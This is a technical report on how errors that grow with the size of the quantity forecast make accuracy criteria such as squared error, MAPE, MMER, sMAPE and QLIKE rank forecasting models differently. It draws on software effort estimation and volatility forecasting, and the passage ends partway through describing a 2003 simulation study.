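# How heteroscedastic errors affect the ranking of forecast models under different accuracy criteria

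## Errors that grow with size, and the criteria that judge forecasts

A forecast error is the difference between the predicted value and the actual one. In many fields, the typical error depends on the size of the quantity being forecast. A software team might miss by 30 hours on a job it planned at 100 hours, but it would rarely come within 30 hours on a job of 10,000. Statisticians call errors heteroscedastic when their variance differs between cases. This report deals with the kind in the example, where the spread of the errors grows with the quantity forecast.

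To compare two forecasting models, an analyst runs both on the same cases, scores each forecast with a formula, averages the scores and picks the model with the lower average. The formula is the accuracy criterion (also called a scoring function, loss function or error measure). When errors grow with size, common criteria can rank the same models in opposite orders, even if every calculation is correct.

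Researchers and businesses also tend to use different accuracy criteria. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) found 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the International Journal of Forecasting that reported average forecast scores. Of these, 21 used squared error and 8 used absolute percentage error. Surveys of businesses show the opposite preference. In one from 2007, 44% of respondents used percentage errors and 9% used squared errors. A firm that adopts the method with the best published record may therefore be relying on a ranking based on a different criterion from its own.

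### Constant spread, constant percentage, and what lies between

Here m is the level that an ideal model would predict for a case, and A is the actual outcome. With additive error, A equals m plus a random amount whose spread is the same for every case. With multiplicative error, A equals m times a random factor, so the spread in hours is proportional to m. If the factor is usually between 0.7 and 1.3, the outcome is usually within 30 hours of m for a 100-hour job and within 3,000 hours for a 10,000-hour job.

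Taking logarithms turns multiplicative errors into additive ones. If A = m · exp(ε), with ε normally distributed around zero, then ln A = ln m + ε, and the error on the log scale has constant spread. In *Transformation and Weighting*, Ruppert uses this lognormal case as the standard example of a transformation that removes heteroscedasticity. The level m is the median of A, and the mean is higher because the long upper tail pulls it up.

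Both kinds of error are special cases of a more general form, in which the standard deviation of A is c · m^g for some constant c. Ruppert gives this power form as a typical variance model for regression, and *Generalized least squares (GLS)*, a chapter of a statistics textbook for ecologists, lists it among the variance functions that standard software can fit. The size exponent g does most of the work. Suppose c is such that a 100-hour project has a standard deviation of 30 hours:

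| g | Spread at 100 hours | Spread at 10,000 hours | Relative spread at 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 hours | 30 hours | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 30 hours | 300 hours | 3% |
| 1 | 30 hours | 3,000 hours | 30% |

The spread of the errors is constant when g = 0, and the relative spread is constant when g = 1, which is the multiplicative case. When g is between 0 and 1, larger projects have a wider spread of errors in hours but a narrower one in percentage terms.

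If a project consists of many independent, equally uncertain tasks, the variances add up and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of tasks, which gives g = 0.5. A single cause that stretches every task at once, such as a team slower than planned, pushes g towards 1. Real projects presumably have both kinds of error. Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, also work out a mixed case, in which an error may be as large as a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage of the quantity, so the fixed amount dominates for small quantities and the percentage for large ones. Software data sets provide some evidence on whether relative error is constant across project sizes.

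These effects can arise in ordinary data. Ruppert notes that ignoring a twofold variation in the standard deviation is enough to make prediction intervals seriously wrong. In the table, the standard deviation varies by a factor of 10 at g = 0.5 and 100 at g = 1.

### The criteria

Let F be the forecast and A the actual value, both positive. For a single case the main criteria are:

- Squared error: (A − F)². Its average is the mean squared error, and the square root of that average is the RMSE.
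- Absolute error: |A − F|.
- MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error: |A − F| / A. Software researchers call the average MMRE and the single-case value MRE.
- MMER, the mean magnitude of error relative to the estimate: |A − F| / F.
- sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error: |A − F| divided by the mean of A and F.
- Balanced relative error: |A − F| divided by the smaller of A and F.
- Squared log error: (ln F − ln A)².

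Names and definitions vary between papers. Kitchenham, MacDonell and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing Prediction Systems*, write EMMRE for MMER. Gneiting calls MMER's single-case form the relative error, a term most other authors use for the version with the actual value in the denominator. Kreinovich and colleagues derive sMAPE without the factor of two.

Squared and absolute error have units (hours squared and hours). The other five criteria do not, which restricts the form they can take. Tornqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, required that a measure of relative difference give the same value whether heights are recorded in centimetres or inches. Multiplying both numbers by any positive constant must therefore leave the measure unchanged. If the constant is one divided by the first number, the first number becomes 1 and the second becomes the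 ratio of the second to the first, so the measure can depend only on that ratio.

It is convenient to take the logarithm of that ratio, u = ln(F / A). A perfect forecast has u = 0, a forecast that is too high has positive u, and one that is too low has negative u. Since F = A · e^u, the actual value cancels from every relative criterion:

- MAPE: |e^u − 1|
- MMER: |e^(−u) − 1|
- sMAPE: 2 · tanh(|u| / 2)
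- Balanced relative error: e^|u| − 1
- Squared log error: u²

For sMAPE, dividing |F − A| by (F + A) / 2 gives 2 · |e^u − 1| / (e^u + 1), which equals 2 tanh(|u| / 2). Replacing u with −u turns MAPE into MMER and vice versa.

All these curves are similar when errors are small. For a forecast 10% too high, MAPE is 0.100, MMER is 0.091, and sMAPE and the absolute value of u are both 0.095. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022), a paper on predicting the running time of programs, notes that sMAPE and the absolute log ratio agree to first order when relative errors are small. This may partly explain why *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between measures when ranking methods. There is much less reason to expect the measures to agree when forecasts are routinely off by a factor of two, as in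 software effort estimation.

The curves diverge far from zero. As the forecast approaches zero, MAPE never exceeds 1, while MMER grows without limit. The reverse is true for forecasts that are far too high. Hewamalage and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that, because of the ceiling on MAPE, a model that always forecasts zero scores exactly 100% and can beat a serious model that sometimes overshoots badly. sMAPE has a ceiling of 2 in both directions, and squared log error has no ceiling.

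sMAPE is symmetric in the sense that swapping forecast and actual leaves it unchanged, which is not true of MAPE. But it penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size. If the actual is 100 hours, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have a MAPE of 0.5, while sMAPE is 0.67 for the low forecast and 0.40 for the high one. For this sort of reason, Hewamalage and colleagues call sMAPE arguably less symmetric than MAPE and warn that it may lead an analyst to select a model that slightly overestimates. Except when the forecast is perfect, no criterion that depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual can both stay unchanged when the two are swapped and treat equal errors in either direction alike.

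Kreinovich and colleagues offer a more principled argument for the sMAPE formula. They treat the forecast and the measured outcome as two imperfect readings of one true value, and look for the smallest percentage tolerance that would make both readings acceptable. For readings of 50 and 100, the tolerance is one third, with a true value of 75. In general it is |A − F| / (A + F), or half of sMAPE. The argument applies only if the recorded outcome is itself a rough estimate, which is hard to defend for a closing share price, for example.

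All the relative criteria need positive data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, show ordinary series on which these criteria fail, including monthly lubricant sales with exact zeros and stock returns with negative values. An actual value of zero makes MAPE infinite. sMAPE stays finite, but it then equals 2 for every positive forecast, so it can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

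### Half and double, for a small project and a large one

In a hypothetical example, one project needed 100 hours and another needed 10,000, and each has two forecasts, one of half the actual hours and one of double.

| Criterion | Actual 100, forecast 50 | Actual 100, forecast 200 | Actual 10,000, forecast 5,000 | Actual 10,000, forecast 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio u | −0.693 | +0.693 | −0.693 | +0.693 |
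| Squared error | 2,500 | 10,000 | 25,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Absolute error | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MMER | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| sMAPE | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Balanced relative error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared log error | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For the same proportional miss, the squared error is 10,000 times as large for the large project as for the small one, and the absolute error is 100 times as large. The relative criteria treat the two projects the same but differ in how they weight overestimates and underestimates. A forecast of twice the actual value is penalized twice as much as a forecast of half the actual value under MAPE, half as much under MMER, and equally under the other three.

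Those three criteria also differ in how heavily they penalize large misses. When a forecast goes from being off by a factor of two to being off by a factor of ten, sMAPE rises from 0.67 to 1.64, balanced relative error from 1 to 9, and squared log error from 0.48 to 5.30. A single very inaccurate forecast can therefore lower a model's ranking sharply under squared log error but have little effect under sMAPE.

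For example, Kitchenham and colleagues predicted effort from program size for real software projects, using data that Belady and Lehman reported in 1979. They used three methods: least squares, a robust regression that gives outliers less weight, and a median regression that minimises absolute errors.

| Method | RMSE | MMER | MAPE | Balanced relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1,591 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
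| Robust regression | 1,641 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| Median regression | 1,669 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |

Least squares comes first in two columns and last in the other two. Its forecasts are mostly too high, with a median ratio of forecast to actual of 1.86, and MAPE penalises high forecasts much more heavily than MMER does. The data set has many small projects and a few very large ones, three of which strongly influence the fitted line. The RMSE column shows little, because least squares minimises squared error on the data it is fitted to and was bound to come first there. The results are also fits to known projects, not forecasts of new ones. These caveats do not affect the reversal between MAPE and MMER, because both criteria score the same predictions and differ only in the denominator.

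### Two ways to reorder models

A change of criterion can change the order of models because it changes the target, or because it changes the weighting of cases.

The target of a criterion is the feature of the outcome's distribution that gets the best expected score. Gneiting calls a criterion consistent for the mean, for example, if reporting the mean always scores at least as well in expectation as reporting anything else. The target is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* notes that the best forecast under MAPE differs from both.

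The best forecast can depend on the criterion even when project size is held fixed. Suppose projects of a given size take 50, 100 or 200 hours with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, about 117 hours. The best forecast is 100 under absolute error, sMAPE and squared log error, 50 under MAPE, and 200 under MMER. Four models, each always issuing a different one of these forecasts, could therefore each rank first under some criterion, even though all four have the same knowledge of the project.

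Weighting is about how much small and large cases each contribute to the average. It can reorder models even when the target stays put, because many criteria share a target. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, list several that all target the mean, including squared error, the Poisson deviance and the gamma deviance. (A deviance is a penalty that comes from the likelihood of a statistical model.) In terms of u they are:

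- Squared error: A² · (e^u − 1)²
- Poisson deviance: A · 2(e^u − 1 − u)
- Gamma deviance: 2(u + e^(−u) − 1)

If two projects have the same ratio of forecast to actual but one is 100 times as large, the larger project's error counts 10,000 times as much under squared error, 100 times as much under the Poisson deviance, and the same under the gamma deviance.

Suppose model P forecasts 110 hours for the 100-hour project and 12,000 for the 10,000-hour project, while model Q forecasts 200 and 11,000. P is much more accurate on the small project, and Q is more accurate on the large one.

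| Criterion (average over the two projects) | Model P | Model Q | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2,000,050 | 505,000 | Q |
| Poisson deviance | 177 | 78 | Q |
| Gamma deviance | 0.020 | 0.198 | P |

So choosing the mean as the target does not settle which model ranks first. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017) describes this as the drawback of having a whole family of legitimate criteria for one target. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) summarises a result of Patton's that all criteria with the same target give the same ranking if both forecasts come from correctly specified models and one forecaster's information contains the other's. The guarantee is lost if a model is misspecified, if there is estimation error, or if each forecaster has information the other lacks. Nearly all practical comparisons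 probably involve at least one of these.

MAPE changes both the balance between small and large cases and the target of the forecast. It is absolute error weighted by 1 / A, where A is the actual outcome, so the weight depends on how the project turned out. In the toy case, the 50-hour outcome gets four times the weight of the 200-hour outcome, which lowers the best forecast to 50 hours. A weight that the analyst fixes in advance, for instance from the project's planned size, would change the balance but leave the target at the median.

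The weight of each case also depends on the exponent g. If a model always gets the level m right, only random error remains. A case's expected squared error is then proportional to m^(2g), and its expected percentage error is roughly proportional to m^(g − 1). With multiplicative error (g = 1), a project 100 times as large contributes 10,000 times as much to the average squared error and about the same amount to MAPE. At g = 0.5, it contributes 100 times as much to squared error and only about a tenth as much to MAPE. Percentage criteria therefore weight large and small projects equally only if relative error is constant. When g is below 1, small projects have larger percentage errors and contribute more to the average.

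The M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods published in 1982, used 1,001 time series. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts how Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield then re-examined the data and showed that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had almost no effect. The series were in different units, so their weighting reflected little more than the choice of units.

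When all cases share a unit, though, the user may want the large ones to carry extra weight. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) defends absolute error for COVID-19 forecasts on this ground. A forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur, even though u is −0.693 in both cases and MAPE treats them as equal. Kitchenham and colleagues make a similar point about software. An estimator may be content to judge forecasts by ratios, but a project manager has to absorb the error in hours, which decides whether the project makes money. By contrast, Tofallis (2015) argues in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* that relative accuracy is particularly relevant when scatter grows with size. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on the consequences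 of an error, which cannot be determined from the forecast data.

Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the criterion in advance or naming a target and using a criterion consistent with it. Fissler and colleagues also put the choice of target first. Several criteria can share a target, so an analyst who names a target still has to say how much large cases should count. A claim that Model Q is best can be checked only if it specifies the target and the criterion. For the two projects here, Model Q is the better forecast of mean effort, scored in squared hours.

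## Three forecasters of a volatile asset: what each criterion rewards

A criterion can be tested on a case where the best forecaster is undisputed. Gneiting built such a case by simulating the daily value of a volatile asset. Each day's asset value, A, is the square of a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The variance equals 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's asset value, so volatile days cluster. Over the long run, the variance and the asset value both average 1.

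On a day with variance σ², the asset value has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of about 1.4σ². This is a severe case of multiplicative error, in which the spread is proportional to the level.

Three forecasters predict each value one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and the day's variance, and forecasts the mean, σ². The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Their average scores over 100,000 forecasts were:

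| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | MAPE | MMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician comes first only on squared error. The pessimist wins narrowly on absolute error and by a factor of 18 on MAPE, and the optimist wins on MMER.

The MAPE column mostly measures how high the forecasts are. On a few days the asset value A is almost zero, so the error for a forecast F, |A − F| / A, is practically F / A. Those days dominate the average, and each contributes in proportion to the forecast. The optimist's MAPE is 100 times the pessimist's because the optimist's forecast is 100 times as high.

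MMER has the opposite flaw. Its penalty for a high forecast never exceeds 1, so someone who forecast a billion every day would score only about 0.03 worse than the statistician. The statistician is at a disadvantage on absolute error because the mean of a skewed distribution is a poor guess at a typical value, and the asset is below its mean, σ², on 68% of days.

Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge, also knows the criterion in advance, and reports the forecast that minimises the expected score. Mr. Bayes scores 5.07 on squared error, 0.86 on absolute error, 1.00 on MAPE and 0.75 on MMER, and no other forecaster beats him on any of them. The statistician's information is useful under every criterion, but her forecast of the mean is optimal only for squared error.

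### Consistent criteria and the beta-median

Gneiting's explanation relies on consistency. A criterion is consistent if no forecast has a better expected score than the target itself, and strictly consistent if every other forecast has a worse one. Fissler and colleagues compare strict consistency to a "truth serum" because forecasters can do no better on average than to report the target they were asked for.

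Under mild conditions, the criteria consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form φ(A) − φ(F) − φ′(F)(A − F), where φ is a convex function. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. The criteria consistent for the median are those of the form |g(F) − g(A)|, where g is an increasing function. Absolute error has this form, and so does the absolute log ratio |u|, for which g is the logarithm. Some features of a distribution have no consistent criterion. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance defined as the average outcome in the worst tail.

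MAPE belongs to neither family, because it multiplies the absolute error by 1 / A. Gneiting proves that if a criterion targets some feature of the outcome's distribution, multiplying the criterion by a weight w(A) makes it target the same feature of the distribution whose density is proportional to w(A) times the original density. MAPE therefore targets the median of a distribution in which small outcomes are more likely, and large ones less likely, than in the original.

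The same argument covers MMER. Both criteria have the form |1 − (A / F)^β|, with β = −1 for MAPE and β = 1 for MMER. This equals A^β · |F^(−β) − A^(−β)|, a weight of A^β times a criterion that is consistent for the median. The best forecast is therefore the median after reweighting the density by A^β, which Gneiting calls the beta-median. In the earlier example of a project that takes 50, 100 or 200 hours, reweighting gives a probability of four sevenths to the 50-hour outcome under MAPE and to the 200-hour outcome under MMER, so each is the median and the best forecast under its criterion.

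*Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) points out that the (−1)-median is never above the ordinary median and is sometimes much lower. The paper uses a modified percentage error that handles outcomes of zero by setting the error to F / (1 + F). If anything, this modification lowers the best forecast further, and the best forecast is often zero when zero or very low outcomes are likely.

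### The best forecast for the simulated asset

For the simulated asset, the best forecast under each criterion is a multiple of the day's variance, except under MAPE:

| Criterion | Best forecast | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | As close to zero as possible | No (−1)-median exists |
| Squared log error | 0.281σ² | Geometric mean |
| Absolute error | 0.455σ² | Median |
| sMAPE | About 0.69σ² | No standard name |
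| Squared error | σ² | Mean |
| MMER | 2.366σ² | Median after reweighting by A |

The values for squared log error and sMAPE are derived from the same distribution rather than taken from Gneiting. The MAPE entry is a limiting case because the density of the asset value is so high near zero that dividing it by A gives a function with an infinite integral. That function has no median, and a smaller forecast always has a lower expected score. Mr. Bayes got his score of 1.00 by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day.

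Squared log error is the expected value of (ln F − ln A)², which is smallest when ln F equals the mean of ln A. The best forecast is therefore the geometric mean of A, the exponential of that mean. This would equal the median of A if the distribution of ln A were symmetric, but the distribution has a long lower tail. ln A is 2.2 above ln σ² when the random number behind the asset value is three standard deviations from zero, and 9.2 below it when that number is a hundredth of a standard deviation from zero. Such low values pull the mean of ln A down to ln σ² − 1.27, below its median of ln σ² − 0.79.

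According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting theory and practice, the best forecast under sMAPE is generally not a named statistic such as the mean or median, so an analyst has to find it numerically. Here it is above the median, whereas the best forecast under squared log error is below it. sMAPE levels off for large misses, so days with values near zero affect it much less than they affect squared log error.

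Heavier tails raise the MMER target further. If the random numbers come from a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance, the target rises from 2.366σ² to 3.405σ².

### Targets under lognormal error

The asset's standard deviation exceeds its mean, a more extreme spread than in most forecasting problems. The lognormal model gives less extreme figures and a formula for the best forecast under each criterion. If ln A is normally distributed with mean ln m and standard deviation s, the median, m, minimizes expected absolute error, and the mean, m · e^(s²/2), minimizes expected squared error.

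For MAPE and MMER, let v be ln A. A weight of A^β is then e^(βv), so the reweighted density of v is proportional to exp(−(v − ln m)² / (2s²) + βv). Completing the square shows that this is a normal density with the same standard deviation, centred on ln m + βs². A normal distribution's median is its centre, so MAPE (β = −1) targets m · e^(−s²) and MMER (β = 1) targets m · e^(s²).

Squared log error targets the median, m, because the mean of ln A is ln m. sMAPE also targets m, at least when errors are lognormal, although a forecaster's blog post, Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you’re precise?*, calls it "a complete mystery" on the grounds that nobody knows what it targets. sMAPE rises with the size of u and ignores its sign, and the distribution of ln A is symmetric with a single peak at ln m, so the best value of ln F is ln m. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem of Granger's that makes this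 argument for ordinary forecast errors.

| Criterion | Target | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | m · e^(−s²) | 0.96m | 0.85m | 0.70m |
| Absolute error, sMAPE, squared log error | m | 1.00m | 1.00m | 1.00m |
| Squared error | m · e^(s²/2) | 1.02m | 1.08m | 1.20m |
| MMER | m · e^(s²) | 1.04m | 1.17m | 1.43m |

About two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of e^s of the median. That factor is 1.22 for s = 0.2, 1.49 for s = 0.4 and 1.82 for s = 0.6. When s = 0.2, the targets are so close that the choice among them hardly matters. When s = 0.6, the forecast that does best under MMER is twice the one that does best under MAPE.

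The MAPE target is also the mode of the lognormal distribution, its most likely value, though this match does not hold for distributions in general. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) gives an example with two quantities. The first has a mode of 6.73, a median of 7 and a mean of 7.14, which corresponds to s of about 0.2. The second has a mode of 12.80, a median of 14 and a mean of 14.64, which corresponds to s of about 0.3.

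These targets have a large effect on scores. With s = 0.6, the expected MAPE is 67% for a model that always forecasts the true mean, 54% for one that always forecasts the true median, and 45% for one that forecasts 30% below the median. The last model's score is a third lower than the first's, even though all three models have the same information about every case and their forecasts differ only by a constant factor.

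Squaring the percentage errors favors even lower forecasts. Park and Stefanski showed in 1998 that the best forecast of an outcome A under squared percentage error is the mean of 1 / A divided by the mean of 1 / A². If A is lognormal with median m, and log A has standard deviation s, this is m · e^(−1.5s²), or 0.58m when s = 0.6.

### Stock prices and population counts

Stock analysts' price forecasts show the same effect in real data. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining several analysts' forecasts for a company into one, using data from the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, a database of analysts' estimates. Methods that always give a lower figure than the mean or median of the forecasts generally scored better on percentage-error criteria, while methods that always give a higher figure ranked better on criteria that divide by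 the forecast. All the methods combined the same forecasts, so the scores partly reflected whether a method gave lower or higher figures. The paper warns that such criteria may inadvertently give forecasters an incentive for pessimism or optimism.

Gneiting's example of the problem is the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census on five measures, including root mean squared error and MAPE. He says it is impossible to design estimates that minimise both, because the two criteria have different targets.

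Advice on using several criteria at once differs. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that organisations use multiple measures of accuracy, and Gneiting agrees, provided that all the measures are consistent for the same target. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* reports Kolassa's view that an analyst who uses several criteria needs a separate point forecast for each. Kolassa also argues that it makes no sense to fit a model by squared error if it will be evaluated by absolute error. *Modern Forecasting*, by contrast, holds that the criterion should follow from the purpose of the forecast, however the analyst fitted the model. The lognormal formulas suggest a way to reconcile these views. An analyst can convert a forecast of the mean into a forecast of the median by dividing it by e^(s²/2), so the fitting method matters less than making this conversion before scoring.

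### QLIKE, a ratio criterion that targets the mean

None of the four ratio criteria in the lognormal table targets the mean, which is often what the user needs. An insurer's total claims, for example, depend on the mean claim, not the median. QLIKE, which is widely used in research on financial volatility, does target the mean, even though it depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual. Its formula is A / F − ln(A / F) − 1, or e^(−u) + u − 1 in terms of u, which is half the gamma deviance.

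The mean minimizes the expected score, which is E[A] / F + ln F plus terms that do not involve F. The derivative with respect to F is −E[A] / F² + 1 / F, which is zero when F = E[A]. The result holds for any positive outcome with a finite mean and a finite mean logarithm, whether or not the errors are lognormal.

QLIKE penalises a forecast of half the actual value by 0.31 and a forecast of twice the actual value by 0.19. Because of this asymmetry, the best forecast under QLIKE is the arithmetic mean, which is higher than the geometric mean that minimises squared log error.

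In Gneiting's simulation, the statistician's expected QLIKE score is 1.27, the optimist's is at least 2.08, and the pessimist's is at least 17.3. The statistician also ranks first on squared error, but there the pessimist ranks ahead of the optimist. This is because a forecast of 5 usually misses by about 4, while a forecast of 0.05 usually misses by less than 1. QLIKE ranks the optimist ahead because 0.05 is one twentieth of the average value, while 5 is only five times the average. Two criteria that both target the mean can therefore rank flawed forecasts differently.

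### When the truth itself is a noisy measurement

Volatility forecasters want to predict the variance of an asset's return, but nobody observes that variance, even afterwards. They often use the squared daily return instead. If the average return is zero, the squared return equals the true variance on average, though it may be far off on any one day. Gneiting's simulated asset value is mathematically a squared return of this kind, so the same multiples of σ² apply.

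Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, asks which criteria still rank forecasts correctly when such a proxy replaces the true variance. He calls a criterion robust if it ranks any two forecasts by expected score in the same order whether it uses the true variance or any proxy that is right on average. Of nine criteria common in volatility research, only squared error and QLIKE are robust. The others include absolute error, squared log error and MMER. He also proves that squared error is the only robust criterion that depends solely on the difference between proxy and forecast, and that QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio.

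In a robust criterion, every term that involves both the forecast and the proxy is linear in the proxy. QLIKE, for example, contains proxy / F, and its other proxy term, log(proxy), does not involve the forecast. If the proxy is too high on some days and too low on others, the errors therefore cancel in the average, and the forecasts compare as they would with the true variance.

The errors no longer cancel in this way once the proxy is logged. The log of an unbiased proxy for σ² is biased downward, because the logarithm falls much further for a very low reading than it rises for a high one. With normally distributed returns, the log of the squared return averages 1.27 below the log of the true variance. Suppose one forecaster always reports σ² exactly and another always reports 0.281σ².

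| Expected squared log error | Forecast σ² | Forecast 0.281σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against the true variance | 0 | 1.61 |
| Scored against the squared return | 6.55 | 4.93 |

The first forecaster always gives the true variance, but the second scores better against the squared return, even though its forecast is always 72% too low. Researchers had often used logs and absolute errors to keep a few extreme days from deciding the ranking, and Patton shows that this can lead them to select an inferior forecast. If returns are normally distributed, the best forecasts under his nine criteria range from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it. He suggests that this may explain why published comparisons of volatility models produce conflicting rankings.

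A better proxy, such as realised variance (the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day), reduces the distortion. If the variance is constant during the day and returns are normal, the best forecast under squared log error rises from 0.28 of the true variance to 0.92 with half-hourly returns and 0.99 with five-minute returns. For many assets, though, reliable data at such short intervals do not exist. Patton also accepts that a non-robust criterion is legitimate if it describes the user's actual losses from forecast errors. In that case the user wants to forecast something other than the variance, and the proxy no longer serves as a substitute for the true value.

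Robust criteria can still disagree with each other. Patton compared two simple forecasts of the variance of IBM's share returns over 2,500 trading days ending in 2003: the average squared return over the previous 60 days, and RiskMetrics, an average that gives recent days more weight. RiskMetrics ranked higher under QLIKE, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level when the proxy came from intraday returns. The 60-day average ranked higher under squared error, but not significantly. Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, show that two robust criteria may produce completely contradictory rankings, and therefore challenge the practice of using only robust criteria. The log criteria can still rank a wrong forecast above the true variance, but an analyst with two imperfect models needs some further reason to prefer QLIKE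 or squared error.

### Matching the criterion to the growth of the variance

One such reason is statistical precision. Fissler and colleagues link each criterion to how the variance grows with the mean. In the Tweedie family of distributions, the variance is proportional to the mean raised to a power p. Since the variance is the square of the standard deviation, p is twice the size exponent g. Each member of the family has its own deviance.

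| Size exponent g | Variance power p | Distribution | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Normal | Squared error |
| 0.5 | 1 | Poisson | Poisson deviance |
| 1 | 2 | Gamma | Gamma deviance (twice QLIKE) |
| 1.5 | 3 | Inverse Gaussian | Inverse Gaussian deviance |

When the forecast F is close to the outcome A, each deviance is approximately (A − F)² / F^p. The denominator grows at the same rate as the variance, so large and small cases contribute about equally to the random noise in the average. With squared error, most of that noise comes from the large cases when errors are multiplicative.

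Fissler and colleagues also give an argument from the theory of hypothesis testing. If one of two fully specified distributions generated the data, the most powerful test of which one did uses the ratio of their likelihoods. When the criterion comes from the likelihood, the difference between two models' total scores is the logarithm of that ratio. They know of no general theorem that identifies the best criterion when the distributions are not fully specified, so they ran a simulation. The outcomes followed a gamma distribution whose variance was twice the square of its mean, as Gneiting's asset value does on a given day. They compared a model that ignored all information about the cases with a correctly specified one. Over 100 repetitions, the gamma deviance needed the fewest test cases to give a stable estimate of the difference, followed by the Poisson and inverse Gaussian deviances,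 which were close to each other. They warn that the results are very sensitive to small changes in the distribution.

Gneiting's simulation shows how unstable squared error can be under multiplicative error. The variance equation implies that the statistician's squared error should average about 11 in the long run, but after 100,000 forecasts the average was 5.07. Rare bursts of extreme variance account for much of the long-run average, and this run had too few of them. The statistician's QLIKE score has the same distribution every day, so its average settles quickly. Gneiting notes that Patton and Sheppard recommend QLIKE for volatility forecasts for a similar reason, its greater power to detect a difference between two forecasters.

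The matching rule requires an estimate of g and assumes the user has no particular loss function in mind. When the user's purpose supplies a meaningful one, Fissler and colleagues advise using it directly.

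## The 2003 software effort simulation: when percentage error rejects the true model

Software effort estimation means predicting how many hours of work a program will take, usually from its size. The field's standard criterion has long been MAPE, which Conte, Dunsmore and Shen promoted in a 1986 textbook under the name MMRE. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues noted in *What accuracy statistics really measure* (2001) that almost the entire software metrics community relied on it. Many papers also reported pred(25), the percentage of forecasts that fall within 25% of the actual value. By custom, a model counted as good if its MAPE was at most 0.25 and its pred(25) was at least 75.

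Kitchenham and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. The first can also be unattainable when errors are lognormal. The lowest expected MAPE any forecast can then achieve is 2Φ(s) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and s is the standard deviation of log effort around its predicted level. This minimum exceeds 0.25 when s exceeds 0.32, and software projects often vary far more than that. Kemerer's test of four estimation models on 15 business projects produced MAPEs between 85% and 772%.

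*Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models* (Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd, 2005) lists the advantages that researchers had claimed for MAPE. MAPE does not depend on whether a firm records effort in hours or months. Supposedly, it also allows comparisons between data sets and between any two kinds of model, and its expected value does not vary with project size. Testing the claim about size requires project data, but a simulation can test whether MAPE picks the better of two models.

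### A cut of 63% that improves the score

The problem first appears in a set of Finnish software projects. The 38 projects with complete data range from 65 to 1,814 function points (FP) and took between 460 and 23,000 hours. Function points measure software size by what the software does for its user. A regression on the log scale gives a forecast of e^1.70 · FP^1.05 hours, with s = 0.79.

Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003), in *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE*, lowered the intercept of this line from 1.7 to 0.7 and left the slope unchanged. This cut every forecast by 63%, from about 3,700 hours to about 1,400 for a project of 500 function points. MAPE improved from 0.79 to 0.59.

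Lognormal errors are enough to explain this, without any special feature of the Finnish projects. If s = 0.79, the expected MAPE is 0.78 for the original line and 0.61 for the lowered one, close to the observed figures. An intercept of about 1.08 would give the lowest expected MAPE, 0.57.

### The simulation

With real projects, nobody knows the true relationship between size and effort, so a critic could reply that the lowered line might be the better one. Foss and colleagues therefore generated artificial projects from a formula they chose themselves:

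effort = e^3.03 · FP^0.943 · I

Here, I is a lognormal random factor with an arithmetic mean of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.6, so the errors are multiplicative. The true model is the same formula without I, and it gives the mean effort for projects of each size. Doubling the size multiplies mean effort by 1.92.

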